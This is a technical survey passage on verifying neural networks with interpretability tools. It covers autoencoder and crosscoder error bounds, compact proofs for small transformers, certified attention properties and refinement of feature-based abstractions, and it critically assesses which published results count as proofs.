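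Passing the test is weak evidence that the proxy behaves like the model. The bound counts the reconstruction error twice, once in the proxy's loss and again as the gap, so its limit is roughly the model's own loss plus twice the gap. With a loss of 5.3 bits and a threshold of 16.97 bits, a layer can pass with a gap of up to about 5.8 bits. Layer 20 passes comfortably, even though the proxy's top prediction differs from the model's for almost two thirds of tokens.

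The trend is similar on other tasks. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense in which guessing scores about 25%, the original model scores 63%. The restricted proxy scores 27% at layer 4 and 58% at layer 30.

### How the error grows through later layers

An early layer could have a high loss because the autoencoder reconstructs it badly, or because the many layers above it amplify a small error. To separate these causes, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and altered computations both a few layers above the replacement and at the output. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

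In Llama-3-8B, the initial difference between the reconstruction and the original and the number of remaining layers both contribute to the difference at the output. For reconstructions at layers 4 and 8, the difference is noticeable at the start, grows sharply within one or two layers, and exceeds 11 bits by the output. At layers 12 to 20, it starts smaller but still accumulates. At layers 24 to 30, it starts low and hardly grows. Because the initial difference varies with the starting layer, the number of remaining layers can't be the only cause.

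Reconstruction error affects where to cut a network in a proof. A late cut leaves fewer layers in which the error can grow, but the verifier has to establish what the many layers before the cut can produce. Late layers may also have lost the concept that the property is about, as Cheng and colleagues found with the Audi network.

For GPT-2 Small, however, the fixed-pool certificate gave similar bounds at all six layers that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tried, from layer 0 to layer 10. They attribute the difference to how each model and its autoencoders were trained.

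The encoding rule may also have contributed. To compare models on equal terms, the test kept only the 64 strongest features in every autoencoder, but the autoencoders were not all trained this way. The GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B autoencoders use ReLU and have no fixed limit. The Llama-3-8B autoencoder uses TopK with k = 192, so the test discarded two thirds of the features it would normally use. At layer 30, a stricter version of the certificate, which must hold for all feature pools of the same size at once, needed about 774,000 sequences to become informative with k = 16, but only about 1,000 with k = 128.

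Delisle and Tan's results also suggest that the failure at layer 16 is not inherent in the layer. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on reconstructions from block 16, its loss rose by 0.13 bits, compared with a gap of 5.4 bits for Llama-3-8B at layer 16. They used a newer version of the model, different text and their own autoencoders, trained with the same 64-feature limit they used in the test. The comparison can't show which of these differences matters most, but a bad certificate doesn't necessarily mean that a layer can't be reconstructed well.

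### Rare features and unfamiliar text

The certificate gives an upper bound on the original model's average loss on text from the same source as the held-out sequences. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, the bound rose but remained informative, and for entirely random text it became vacuous. Even on ordinary text, the certificate does not limit the loss on any particular sentence. It also does not establish that a feature means what its label suggests, or that the network depends on the feature.

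One of their experiments shows how little can be learned about individual features from the average loss. At layer 30, they removed from the pool every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text, about 14% of the dictionary. This removed at least one of the 64 strongest features on 89% of held-out inputs, and the next strongest took its place. The proxy's average loss rose by only 0.0001 bits, but the bound, which adds the full 17 bits for each affected input, rose from 7.9 to 22.9 bits and became vacuous.

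The large increase shows how conservative the mismatch term is, since the missing features had almost no effect on the proxy's average loss. But that loss could look just as good if the dictionary lacked the feature for a rare situation covered by a safety requirement.

In another experiment, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the coefficients' values the same but randomly reassigned them to different features. The reconstruction-loss gap rose substantially for all three models, so a good reconstruction requires the learned pairing of coefficients and feature directions. They point out that this would also be true of a dictionary whose features meant nothing to people.

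## Bounds that hold for every input

A bound on the average error still allows a large error on a rare input. To prove something about every permitted input, a verifier needs an error set R that contains the reconstruction error e = a − â for each of them. It can then check the upper part g on every sum of a possible reconstruction and an error from R. This is sound because the real activation is always one of these sums, but it is an over-approximation because it also combines each reconstruction with errors that occur only on other inputs. The proof succeeds only if R is small and the layers above the cut do not enlarge it too much.

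### How an error grows over several layers

Suppose a proof replaces the activation with a reconstruction at every layer. Let εₗ be a limit on the length of the error at layer l, Kₗ the layer's Lipschitz constant, and τₗ the new error that the reconstruction at layer l introduces. The limits then follow the rule

εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + τₗ

If every K is 3 and every reconstruction adds 0.01, an initial error bound of 0.01 grows to 0.04, 0.13, 0.40 and 1.21 over the first four layers. After ten layers the bound is about 886. If every K were 1, it would be 0.11.

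The rule assumes that the error always points in the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer triples the first entry of a vector and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so the rule gives a bound of 9 times the original error, but the two layers together return the vector unchanged.

Bounding each neuron's error separately loosens the result further, because separate intervals cannot represent that two errors cancel, as in the earlier sum of x and −x.

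*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates such a product for a four-layer toy transformer. It bounds how far the network can depart from its own linear approximation when every number in the input can change by up to 0.005. It also estimates this departure by sampling 30 inputs and multiplying the largest departure found by 1.5.

| Layers passed | Lipschitz constant of the latest layer | Bound from the product | Estimate from samples |
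|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 1.15 | 0.0046 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 124.7 | 0.061 |

After three layers, the bound is about 2,000 times the estimate. Sampling cannot prove that the true maximum is as small as the estimate, but a gap this large suggests that most of the bound comes from the method.

### Compact proofs for a transformer that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, were the first to turn an explanation of how a transformer works internally into a proof about all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so they could also measure the true accuracy by trying them all, and it averaged 99.92%.

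Each transformer has a single attention head, which gives the four numbers positive weights that add up to one and passes on a weighted average of information about them. Gross and colleagues examined the weight matrices and found that raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The largest number therefore tends to dominate the average, and the head copies it to the output.

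A compact proof uses an explanation like this to certify the accuracy with less computation than trying every input. One part is a theorem that a certain calculation never returns more than a model's true accuracy. The other part is the record of running that calculation on a particular model, and the number of arithmetic operations in it serves as the length of the proof. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs, including these:

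| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with the most simplified matrices | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof is named for its number of cases, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It works because attention computes a weighted average. To cover the input 50, 7, 12, 30, the proof checks simpler inputs with the same largest and last number, such as 50, 7, 7, 30 and 50, 12, 12, 30. If the model gets all the simpler inputs right, it also gets any mixture of them right. Each simpler input helps to cover many others, much like an abstract state in a program verifier.

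A sub-cubic proof doesn't have enough steps to check every combination of three numbers, so it uses separate worst cases for parts of the calculation. Gross and colleagues describe this as pessimal ablation. The proof sets the parts that an explanation leaves out to the values that harm the model most, whereas the earlier circuit tests set them to zero or to their average. If the answer is still right with those values, it is right whatever values those parts take. The proof counts all other inputs as wrong, so 70.2% is a lower bound on the accuracy, and the model answers most of the remaining inputs correctly.

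Using the relationship between parts of a computation can tighten a worst-case bound. Suppose a quantity is the sum of y and z − y, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 0.1. Minimising the two terms separately gives −10, because it uses y = 0 in the first term and y = 10 in the second. If we first move the average of the second term over z, which is 0.05 − y, into the first term, the first term becomes 0.05 and the second becomes z − 0.05. The separate minima now add up to 0, which is the true minimum. This rearrangement raised the average accuracy that the sub-cubic proof could certify from 34.9% to 70.2%.

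This approach works only where someone has noticed a pattern. One direction, which represents the size of the number, accounts for almost all of the matrix that determines attention, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next direction. Approximating the whole matrix by this direction causes only a small error. But the matrix is a product of several others, and multiplying them out takes computation that makes the proof longer. When Gross and colleagues instead approximated each factor separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

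They call such errors structureless because the errors have no known pattern that a proof could use. The errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but the only way they found to establish this was to multiply out the matrices. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up across layers. If so, proofs based on features face a serious problem, because the part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct probably contains such errors.

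Better explanations helped within these limits. Some of the proofs approximate the attention matrix by a single direction. These proofs tended to certify a higher accuracy, at the same proof length, for models in which that direction was more dominant. However, the models are tiny, and people had to construct each type of proof by hand.

### A proof built from a crosscoder

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (Manning-Coe et al., 2026) describes how learned features could replace the manual work. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations at several layers, computes a single list of coefficients u, and reconstructs each layer's activations using a separate set of directions for that layer. The same features therefore describe the computation from beginning to end.

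Let fₗ be the function that layer l computes, so that aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁), and let âₗ be the crosscoder's reconstruction. Adding and subtracting fₗ(âₗ₋₁) gives

‖aₗ − âₗ‖ ≤ ‖fₗ(aₗ₋₁) − fₗ(âₗ₋₁)‖ + ‖fₗ(âₗ₋₁) − âₗ‖

The first term is at most Kₗ εₗ₋₁, and the second is the new error τₗ, so this is the rule from the beginning of the section. To limit τₗ without running the layer on every reconstruction, the proof approximates the layer by a sum of functions ψᵥ(uᵥ), each of which depends on only one feature's coefficient:

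τₗ ≤ ‖fₗ(âₗ₋₁) − Σ ψᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ ψᵥ(uᵥ) − âₗ‖

The reconstruction âₗ is also a sum with one term per feature, so the second part can be handled one feature at a time, using single-variable functions that can be tabulated in advance. The first part is the interaction error, which arises because a layer may process two features together differently from how it processes each alone.

Manning-Coe and colleagues work out the interaction error for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer block that processes each token by itself. Before its ReLU, an MLP neuron adds up a bias b and a contribution cⱼ from each active feature. Let feature i make the largest contribution. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so ignoring all the other features changes the neuron's output by a limited amount:

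|ReLU(b + Σ cⱼ) − ReLU(b + cᵢ)| ≤ sum of |cⱼ| over all j except i

Feature j's share of the error is |cⱼ| times the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector. Rescaled to make layers comparable, this product is the paper's measure of how strongly feature j interacts with feature i at that neuron.

For example, if b is 0 and the contributions are 2, −0.5 and 0.3, the neuron's output is 1.8. Keeping only the largest contribution would give 2, an error of 0.2. The bound on the error is larger, 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, because it adds the sizes of the two smaller contributions even though they partly cancel.

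Ordinary crosscoders leave a large interaction error. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, the largest contribution made up only 30% of the total at an average neuron. Manning-Coe and colleagues added a training penalty on the other contributions. This raised the share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 80% with a loss increase of about 20%. The trade-off looked similar in Pythia models whose sizes differed by a factor of about a thousand.

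They also kept only the largest contribution at each neuron in a middle layer and measured how much of the model's performance survived. With a moderate penalty, this retained 63% of what the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty shifted more of the computation to single features but halved the quality of the full reconstruction. The features were about as easy to label with the penalty as without it. In a test with GPT-4o, the labels correctly identified 88% of the tokens that activated a feature and 92% of those that did not, compared with 90% and 91% without the penalty.

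Manning-Coe and colleagues state that their bounds are vacuous for the full network but not for a single MLP layer. They have no complete error formula for attention or for layer normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard size. Their method also starts from a given list of coefficients for each data point, so even tight bounds would cover only the points in a dataset. To cover a region of inputs, the verifier would need limits on the coefficients that hold throughout the region.

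### Certified limits on an autoencoder's error

A verifier can already limit an autoencoder's error over a region if it considers one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an autoencoder δ-equivalent to a model on a set H of activations if

|aᵢ − âᵢ| ≤ δ for every activation a in H and every entry i

The error set R is then a box that extends from −δ to δ along every coordinate. The same definition applies to transcoders, which approximate the output of an MLP instead of reconstructing an activation.

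To find a useful δ, the verifier has to track the connection between an activation and its reconstruction, as Hadad and colleagues had to do for a network and its circuit.

Ladner and Althoff preserve the connection in three steps. They calculate the range of every feature's score over the box H, which is exact because the score is a weighted sum. Within that range, they replace each feature's ReLU by a straight line plus an interval for the deviation. Encoder, lines and decoder then combine into one matrix M, which gives

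a − â = (I − M)a + a constant interval

where I is the identity matrix. The activation now appears only once, so the common part cancels. They prove that the method is sound. It takes time proportional to d²m, where d is the length of the activation and m the number of features, instead of dm² for the direct approach. For their GPT-2 autoencoder, with d = 768 and m = 24,576, this saves a factor of 32. The proof assistant Lean checked the steps that they added to the existing verifier.

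The certificates cover only the activations in H. To build H, Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced words with synonyms or had a language model rephrase the sentence, and recorded the activations at one target word. H is the smallest box that contains these activations. They did not compute it by propagating a set of inputs through the model, so it may leave out activations that other paraphrases produce. The regions that Cheng and colleagues drew around training images have the same limitation.

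At layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier could prove a δ below 1 for a typical sentence, but δ grew in later layers. Searches for bad activations inside the boxes also found larger errors there, so the growth is not due only to a weakness of the verifier. Even a δ of 1 is substantial when the error has to pass through more layers, because in 768 dimensions it allows errors of length up to √768, or about 28.

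The size of the region has a large effect. The table shows the median δ that the verifier could prove at layer 6 when every entry of the activation may change by the same amount. The last column is for an autoencoder that Ladner and Althoff retrained with a penalty on the size of the error set.

| Permitted change per entry | δ, standard autoencoder | δ, retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
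| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

The largest values are coarse, because the search for the smallest provable δ stops after 12 steps. The paraphrase boxes at this layer had a median half-width of 0.69, although most were narrower in some directions. On these boxes, retraining lowered the provable δ by about 90%, to a median of about 50. Retraining also made the autoencoder less accurate on the original sentences, which is probably why the retrained version does worse in the first row.

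### How many features keep their truth value

The same calculation shows that an abstraction with an on-or-off predicate for every feature would have thousands of undecided predicates for one sentence and its close paraphrases. About 74 features of the standard autoencoder were on for an unchanged sentence, but about 8,433 could be on somewhere in the paraphrase box. At most 74 of these can be on throughout the box, so more than 8,300 have no single truth value there. After retraining, 14 features were on for the unchanged sentence and 5,569 could be on somewhere in the box.

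Ladner and Althoff also certify which features stay among the 20 strongest. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible score. Only two or three of the original 20 passed this test, even after retraining.

To find the worst case, they searched the boxes for the activation that changes the top 20 features most. With one word replaced by a synonym, the GPT-2 autoencoder kept about 8 or 9 of the 20 features at its worst layer, and with the whole sentence rephrased, it kept about 2. The other models and autoencoders kept more features after a single synonym replacement, but all lost many under rephrasing.

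These searches can return any point in a box, including combinations of values that no sentence produces. In the paper's main example, the sentence asks how someone could culture a sample, and the synonym is "somebody". The biology features disappear at an activation that the search constructed, and the paper does not show that the sentence with "somebody" produces that activation. The paraphrase tests by Huang and colleagues are better evidence of how often features change in practice because they used real texts. The autoencoder is also not always the cause of a change, since GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word for 21% of the sentences with a single synonym.

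TopK autoencoders need an extra step because whether a feature is selected depends on the values of the other features. The verifier sorts the features into always selected, never selected, and undecided. If k = 32 and 10 features are always selected, exactly 22 of the undecided ones are selected for any activation. The verifier can bound their combined effect on each entry by adding up the 22 largest possible contributions.

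For an autoencoder with 131,072 features on the language model Llama 3.2 1B, the results at layer 1 were:

| Change to the sentence | Undecided features | Largest error found by search (median) | Provable δ (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All earlier content words | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Rephrased by a language model | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

In the last row, the verifier can decide almost none of the features, but it still proves a limit on the error. So an error set can still be informative even when the on-conditions are no longer useful as predicates.

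Ladner and Althoff propose extending the method to a whole model by verifying one block at a time. This would require each block's possible outputs to lie inside the box assumed for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are currently about five times too small for this. Enlarging them would raise δ, as the table for layer 6 shows.

### Certified statements about attention

Zhang and colleagues do not use autoencoders. They certify what an attention head does when the input changes slightly. Let s₁, s₂, … be the head's attention weights on the tokens. The method checks three kinds of statement for every input within a distance ε of the original, measured separately for each number in the tokens' vectors:

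- The token with the largest weight stays the same, or more generally the k tokens with the largest weights do.
- A chosen group of tokens always receives at least a given share of the total weight.
- The entropy of the weights, which is low when a few tokens receive most of the attention, stays within a certain range.

The first two are true-or-false conditions on the network's internal state, so they could serve as predicates.

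Using the fact that the weights add up to one makes more statements provable. Suppose s₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.7, s₂ between 0.2 and 0.45, and s₃ between 0.25 and 0.4. The intervals alone allow s₂ to exceed s₁. But s₁ and s₃ add up to at least 0.65, which leaves at most 0.35 for s₂, so s₁ is always larger than s₂. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any number of tokens above one, there are intervals where this reasoning succeeds and considering each interval separately fails.

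For the first kind of statement, the verifier can avoid the weights altogether. The token with the largest weight is also the one with the highest attention score, and a score is the product of two vectors that both depend on the input. In the first layer of some transformers, the difference between two scores is therefore a quadratic function of the changes. Write each change as εα, with α between −1 and 1, and suppose the difference is

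−0.6 + 0.3α − 0.4α²

Since α² is never negative, the last term cannot raise the difference above −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3, so the competing token always has the lower score. A method that only bounded α² between −1 and 1 would get a limit of 0.1 and fail to prove this.

In later layers, the function is too complicated for this, so Zhang and colleagues replace all the earlier layers with a linear approximation around the original input and add an allowance for its error. The allowance they can prove is the product of Lipschitz constants from the beginning of the section, which is far too large, so for pretrained models they use the estimate from samples. This makes the certificates beyond the first layer strong evidence rather than proofs, because the true error could exceed the estimate. Zhang and colleagues argue that the estimate is safe because it is always well below the provable limit, but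 that does not show that the estimate is itself an upper limit.

Zhang and colleagues encountered this risk when they multiplied the sampled estimate by 1.5. An attack showed that two certificates for GPT-2's next-word prediction were wrong by finding permitted changes that altered the prediction. They then raised the factor to 2, and their attacks broke none of the 450 cases they checked. At the largest ε, the larger factor reduced the share of certified predictions from 54% to 40%.

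For GPT-2 with ε = 0.001, they certified the following shares of the attention patterns they tested. The comparison column shows the share for which a search found no counterexample. A sound method cannot certify a larger share of the same cases.

| Attention layer | Largest weight certified to stay | Survived the search | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.2% | 72.7% | 52.3% |
| Second | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% |
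| Third | 27.1% | 62.5% | 21.9% |

The figures for the third layer come from a single text. The gap between the first two columns of percentages grows partly because the linear approximation keeps only 128 of 6,144 directions of change in the second layer and treats the rest as error.

The results for the second kind of statement have a more serious problem, because some of the certificates are wrong. In GPT-2's first layer, the method certified that the chosen tokens keep their share of attention in 95.4% of cases, but only 89.0% of cases had no counterexample in the search. Zhang and colleagues explain that the search found counterexamples in cases the method had certified. The certified range for the entropy is also narrower than the range of values the search found. Until someone finds the error, these two sets of results should not count as proofs.

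Earlier work had classified two heads in GPT-2's first layer as duplicate-token heads, which attend to a previous occurrence of the current word. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head did this every time and the other did it 36 times. With ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified the first head's pattern on all 60 sentences and the second head's on one. A missing certificate does not prove that the pattern changes, but a predicate based on the first head would be more useful to a verifier.

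All these regions are extremely small. In BERT-tiny, another model in the study, the two most similar tokens differ by 0.03 in at least one number, 15 to 30 times the permitted change of 0.001 to 0.002. No such region contains a second sentence, so the certificates cover numerical changes that no choice of words could cause.

### What tighter bounds cost

Smaller regions make every method above more precise, but more of them are needed to cover all permitted inputs. Splitting a box in half along each of 768 directions produces 2⁷⁶⁸ smaller boxes. Small regions are therefore practical for a claim about one input and its immediate surroundings, but not for a claim about all sentences or all images of pedestrians.

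Another remedy is to build a network whose layers cannot amplify errors much. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, errors from different layers add up instead of multiplying. This is difficult in transformers because each block adds its result to its input. If the added part has a Lipschitz constant of K, the block's constant can be as large as 1 + K. With K = 1, twelve blocks could multiply an error by 4,096. With K = 0.1, the factor is at most about 3.1, but each block can then make only small adjustments.

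Such a limit also restricts what the network can learn. If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, two inputs that are 0.1 apart cannot produce outputs more than 0.1 apart, even if the correct answers are very different. Attention is also difficult to limit because its scores multiply two vectors that both depend on the input. The scores become more sensitive as activations grow, so limiting their sensitivity requires limiting the size of the activations. Developers would have to impose these constraints during training, so this remedy does not help with existing networks.

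Layer normalisation limits activations without retraining, but only weakly. Zhang and colleagues prove that after normalisation, but before the learned rescaling, no entry of an activation with d entries can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value. For GPT-2 this limit is about 27.7, while a typical entry is about 1. Normalisation therefore stops a bound from growing forever, but a bound that reaches this limit is almost uninformative.

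Ladner and Althoff, like Manning-Coe and colleagues, retrained only the autoencoder or crosscoder and left the network unchanged. This reduced the error terms considerably, but it cannot change how strongly the network's layers amplify the remaining error.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case reasoning about structureless errors with typical-case arguments. Suppose an output depends on the sum of 100 small errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 1 or −1. If their signs are statistically independent, the typical size of the sum is only 0.1. A typical-case argument assumes this independence unless there is a known reason not to.

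The resulting estimate may be much closer to the truth than a worst-case bound, but it is not a proof. Unlike the estimate, the average-loss certificate of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal makes no assumption about how the errors are related and has a stated confidence level. If the 100 errors share an unnoticed cause, their sum can be ten times the estimate, and someone looking for a failure would search for the inputs on which this happens.

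## Using features to refine an abstraction

A verifier can't halve a region along every direction, so it has to choose a few. Program verifiers use a spurious counterexample to choose the next predicate, and a network verifier could likewise use one to choose from a dictionary of learned features.

### A refinement loop with features

The loop below combines parts of existing verifiers. As of December 2026, no published system appears to run it on sparse autoencoder features. The loop starts with the set P of permitted inputs as its only region, and with a dictionary of ReLU features at the cut between h and g.

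1. Bound the network's output on the current region. If the bounds exclude every forbidden output, the region is finished.
2. Otherwise, take an abstract counterexample. It consists of an input x\*, an activation a\* and a forbidden output that together satisfy all the verifier's approximations.
3. Run the real network on x\*. If f(x\*) is forbidden, the property is false and the loop stops.
4. If f(x\*) is allowed, choose a feature i whose condition should help to rule out a\*.
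5. Split the region into a part with sᵢ ≥ 0 and a part with sᵢ ≤ 0.
6. Translate each inequality into a constraint on the inputs, recompute the bounds, and return to step 1 for both parts.

If no feature tightens the bounds, the verifier can still reach a definite answer by splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input.

One round is enough to prove y ≤ 1.5 for the earlier network y = a₁ + a₂. The abstract counterexample is (1, 1), and step 3 finds no violation. Splitting on a₁ − a₂ then lowers the bound from 2 to 4/3 in both parts, as shown earlier.

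*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes counterexample-guided methods that follow the same pattern. However, like the method of Elboher and colleagues, they refine a network of merged neurons instead of adding predicates.

*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) presents a verifier closer to the loop above, though without learned features. The verifier encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope, checks whether this set overlaps the forbidden one, tests a candidate input on the real network, and then splits and shrinks the input set. Step 6 is easy here because an input and its activation share the same coordinates β₁, β₂, …, each between −1 and 1, so a condition on a neuron is also a condition on the input. In the paper's example, one neuron equals 1 + (β₁ − β₂)/2, and requiring it to be at least 3/2 means that β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. A feature's half-space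 would translate in the same way, with an allowance for approximation errors below the cut.

### Choosing the feature

Step 4 is the hard part. An obvious rule is to pick a feature whose condition holds at every reachable activation and fails at a\*, which produces a cutting plane rather than a split. The verifier can discard the other side of the condition only after proving that no input reaches it. In the example, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 is such a condition, and proving that no input violates it means proving y ≤ 1, which is stricter than the original property.

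Reachable activations lie on both sides of the boundary of the feature a₁ − a₂, and (1, 1) lies exactly on it, so the feature does not separate (1, 1) from them. The split removes (1, 1) only because each part restricts x, which lowers the upper bound on one of the two neurons. The position of a\* relative to the boundary is therefore a poor guide to how useful a split will be, and the verifier has to estimate how much the split would improve the bounds.

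This estimate has to be fast because there are thousands of candidate features. Zhou and colleagues show that finding the best value of a linear bound under one additional inequality requires choosing only one multiplier, which takes little more than sorting a list with one entry per input. Their extension to several inequalities took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver of similar accuracy. A simple formula also detects when no point in the current input box satisfies an inequality, in which case that side of the split needs no further work. A ranking based on this method would still miss some good features, because it ignores how a split tightens the approximations of individual neurons.

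### Unreachable activations and loose approximations

A counterexample can be spurious even if some input does produce a\*, because the verifier also approximates the layers above the cut. If running the upper part g exactly on a\* gives an allowed output, the approximation of g is too loose at that point. If g(a\*) is forbidden but f(x\*) is not, then x\* does not produce a\*, though another input might. Checking whether any input does is itself a verification problem. The verifier can skip this check, since a wrong diagnosis may lead to an unhelpful split but not to an unsound proof.

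When a\* is unreachable, as (1, 1) is, a feature helps by restoring a connection between neurons below the cut. When the approximation above the cut is loose, the feature has to simplify the neurons there. For example, add a layer to the two-neuron network:

t = a₁ − a₂, b₁ = ReLU(t), b₂ = ReLU(2t), output = b₁ − b₂

The output is never positive, because b₂ is twice b₁. For t between −1 and 1, a verifier that approximates each ReLU separately bounds b₁ above by (t + 1)/2. At t = 0 this allows b₁ = 1/2 and b₂ = 0, so the bound on the output is 1/2. The activation at this point may be (0, 0), which the input x = 0 produces, so the error comes entirely from the approximation.

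Splitting on a₁ − a₂ > 0 removes the error completely, because a₁ − a₂ is the input t of b₁ and half the input of b₂, so both neurons are linear in each part. A feature with a different boundary, such as a₁ > 0.5, removes less of the error. When this feature is on, t is at least 0.5 and both neurons are linear. When it is off, t can still lie anywhere between −1 and 0.5, and the bound falls only from 1/2 to 1/3.

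Existing verifiers avoid this problem by splitting on the signs of the neurons themselves. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) also treats these signs as predicates.

Fixing a loose approximation may not require a new predicate. *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) replaces each non-linear function with a polynomial and a bound on its error. If the proof fails, it uses more precise polynomials for the neurons that matter most, judged mainly by how strongly each neuron affects the output. The method never splits the set of inputs and was up to a thousand times faster than a naive version. Sharygina and colleagues similarly found that, for programs, a more precise calculation with the same predicates removed the false alarm. A verifier should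 therefore run g on a\* before it looks for a new feature.

### When a half-space split can beat a sign split

A sign split makes one neuron linear, whereas a feature split usually only narrows the ranges of many. To compare the two, suppose the input of a ReLU lies between −l and u, with l and u positive. The line that the verifier uses as an upper limit is furthest from the ReLU at zero, where the gap is

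lu / (l + u)

For a range from −1 to 1, the gap is 1/2. A hundred such neurons have a total gap of 50, and a sign split on one of them removes 0.5. A feature split that narrows every range by a twentieth, to between −0.9 and 1, lowers each gap to about 0.474 and the total by about 2.6. This calculation ignores side effects on other neurons, and gaps matter more at some neurons than at others. But it shows that a feature could be worth splitting on when many unstable neurons vary with it.

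*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its verifier checks global robustness, which requires that any two inputs within a small distance ε of each other give similar outputs. The verifier analyses two copies of the network, one for each input. It fixes the sign of the difference between a neuron's values in the two copies, rather than the sign of the neuron itself. This condition is a half-space over two variables and makes neither ReLU linear, so the method is incomplete, meaning that it may never reach an answer on some problems.

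They compared it with two methods that split on individual neurons. The table shows how many problems each method solved that the underlying verifier could not solve without splitting.

| Networks | Problems | Splits on differences | Splits on neurons, standard choice | Splits on neurons, adapted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 230 | 67 | 12 | 9 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 156 | 54 | 23 | 27 |
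| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 156 | 27 | 6 | 8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 158 | 23 | 28 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 33 | 24 | 23 |

The photograph network was the exception. At the smallest ε, splitting on differences solved 5 problems, while splitting on neurons solved 16 with either choice. At the largest ε, splitting on differences solved 8, while splitting on neurons solved 4 with either choice. Fukuda and colleagues found that this network has many more unstable ReLUs than the others of similar structure, so each difference split brings only a small local improvement. They also note that differences are already narrow when ε is small, so splitting them helps less.

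These results show that a split can be the better choice even if it makes no neuron linear. They provide little evidence about learned features, because the differences don't have to be discovered. They come from the property, which limits the difference between two outputs. A feature from an autoencoder has no such built-in connection to the property.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) also splits along directions other than single inputs. It halves a zonotope along its generators, the vectors that span it. The parts overlap slightly, which is harmless because together they still cover the original set.

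### The number of abstract states

An abstraction with n predicates has up to 2ⁿ cells, one for each combination of truth values. Twenty predicates allow 1,048,576 cells. The dictionaries in earlier sections have roughly 16,000 to 131,000 features, and for 16,384 features the number of possible cells has 4,933 digits.

Only a few features are active on any one input, which reduces the number of possible cells, but not nearly enough. If exactly 64 of 16,384 features are on, there are still about 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. Sparsity helps more with a small selection of features. If at most two of 20 selected features can be on together, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 cells instead of about a million. But the verifier has to prove this limit for the region. A TopK autoencoder with k = 64 guarantees only that at most 64 features in the whole dictionary are on, so all 20 selected features could still be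 on at once. Training a ReLU autoencoder encourages sparsity but doesn't guarantee any limit.

Sparsity on single inputs is also weak evidence of how many features keep the same truth value across a region. In the GPT-2 paraphrase boxes, thousands of features had no single truth value, so the verifier would have to split on a few and leave nearly all the others undecided.

This is possible because a search does not have to visit every cell. It stops splitting a region as soon as the bounds settle it, and different regions can use different features. The problems that Fukuda and colleagues solved by splitting on differences took an average of 24 to 116 subproblems, depending on the benchmark. A search of that size can make dozens of splits, but it cannot split on every feature in a dictionary.

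The order of the splits matters too. *BernBRS* (2026) splits several neurons jointly, dividing each neuron's range into a narrow central interval and a part on either side. Splitting p neurons independently would produce 3ᵖ regions. The method instead nests the splits, splitting the next neuron's range only within the central interval of the previous one, which produces at most 2p + 1 regions.

The verifier can use a similar scheme with features, splitting each into two parts, on and off. It splits on feature 1, then splits on feature 2 only where feature 1 is off, and so on, so twenty features produce 21 regions. This suits features that are rarely on, because most inputs pass through several splits before reaching one that is on. But the region where feature 1 is on is not split on the other 19 features, so its bounds may remain loose.

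### From coarse to fine features

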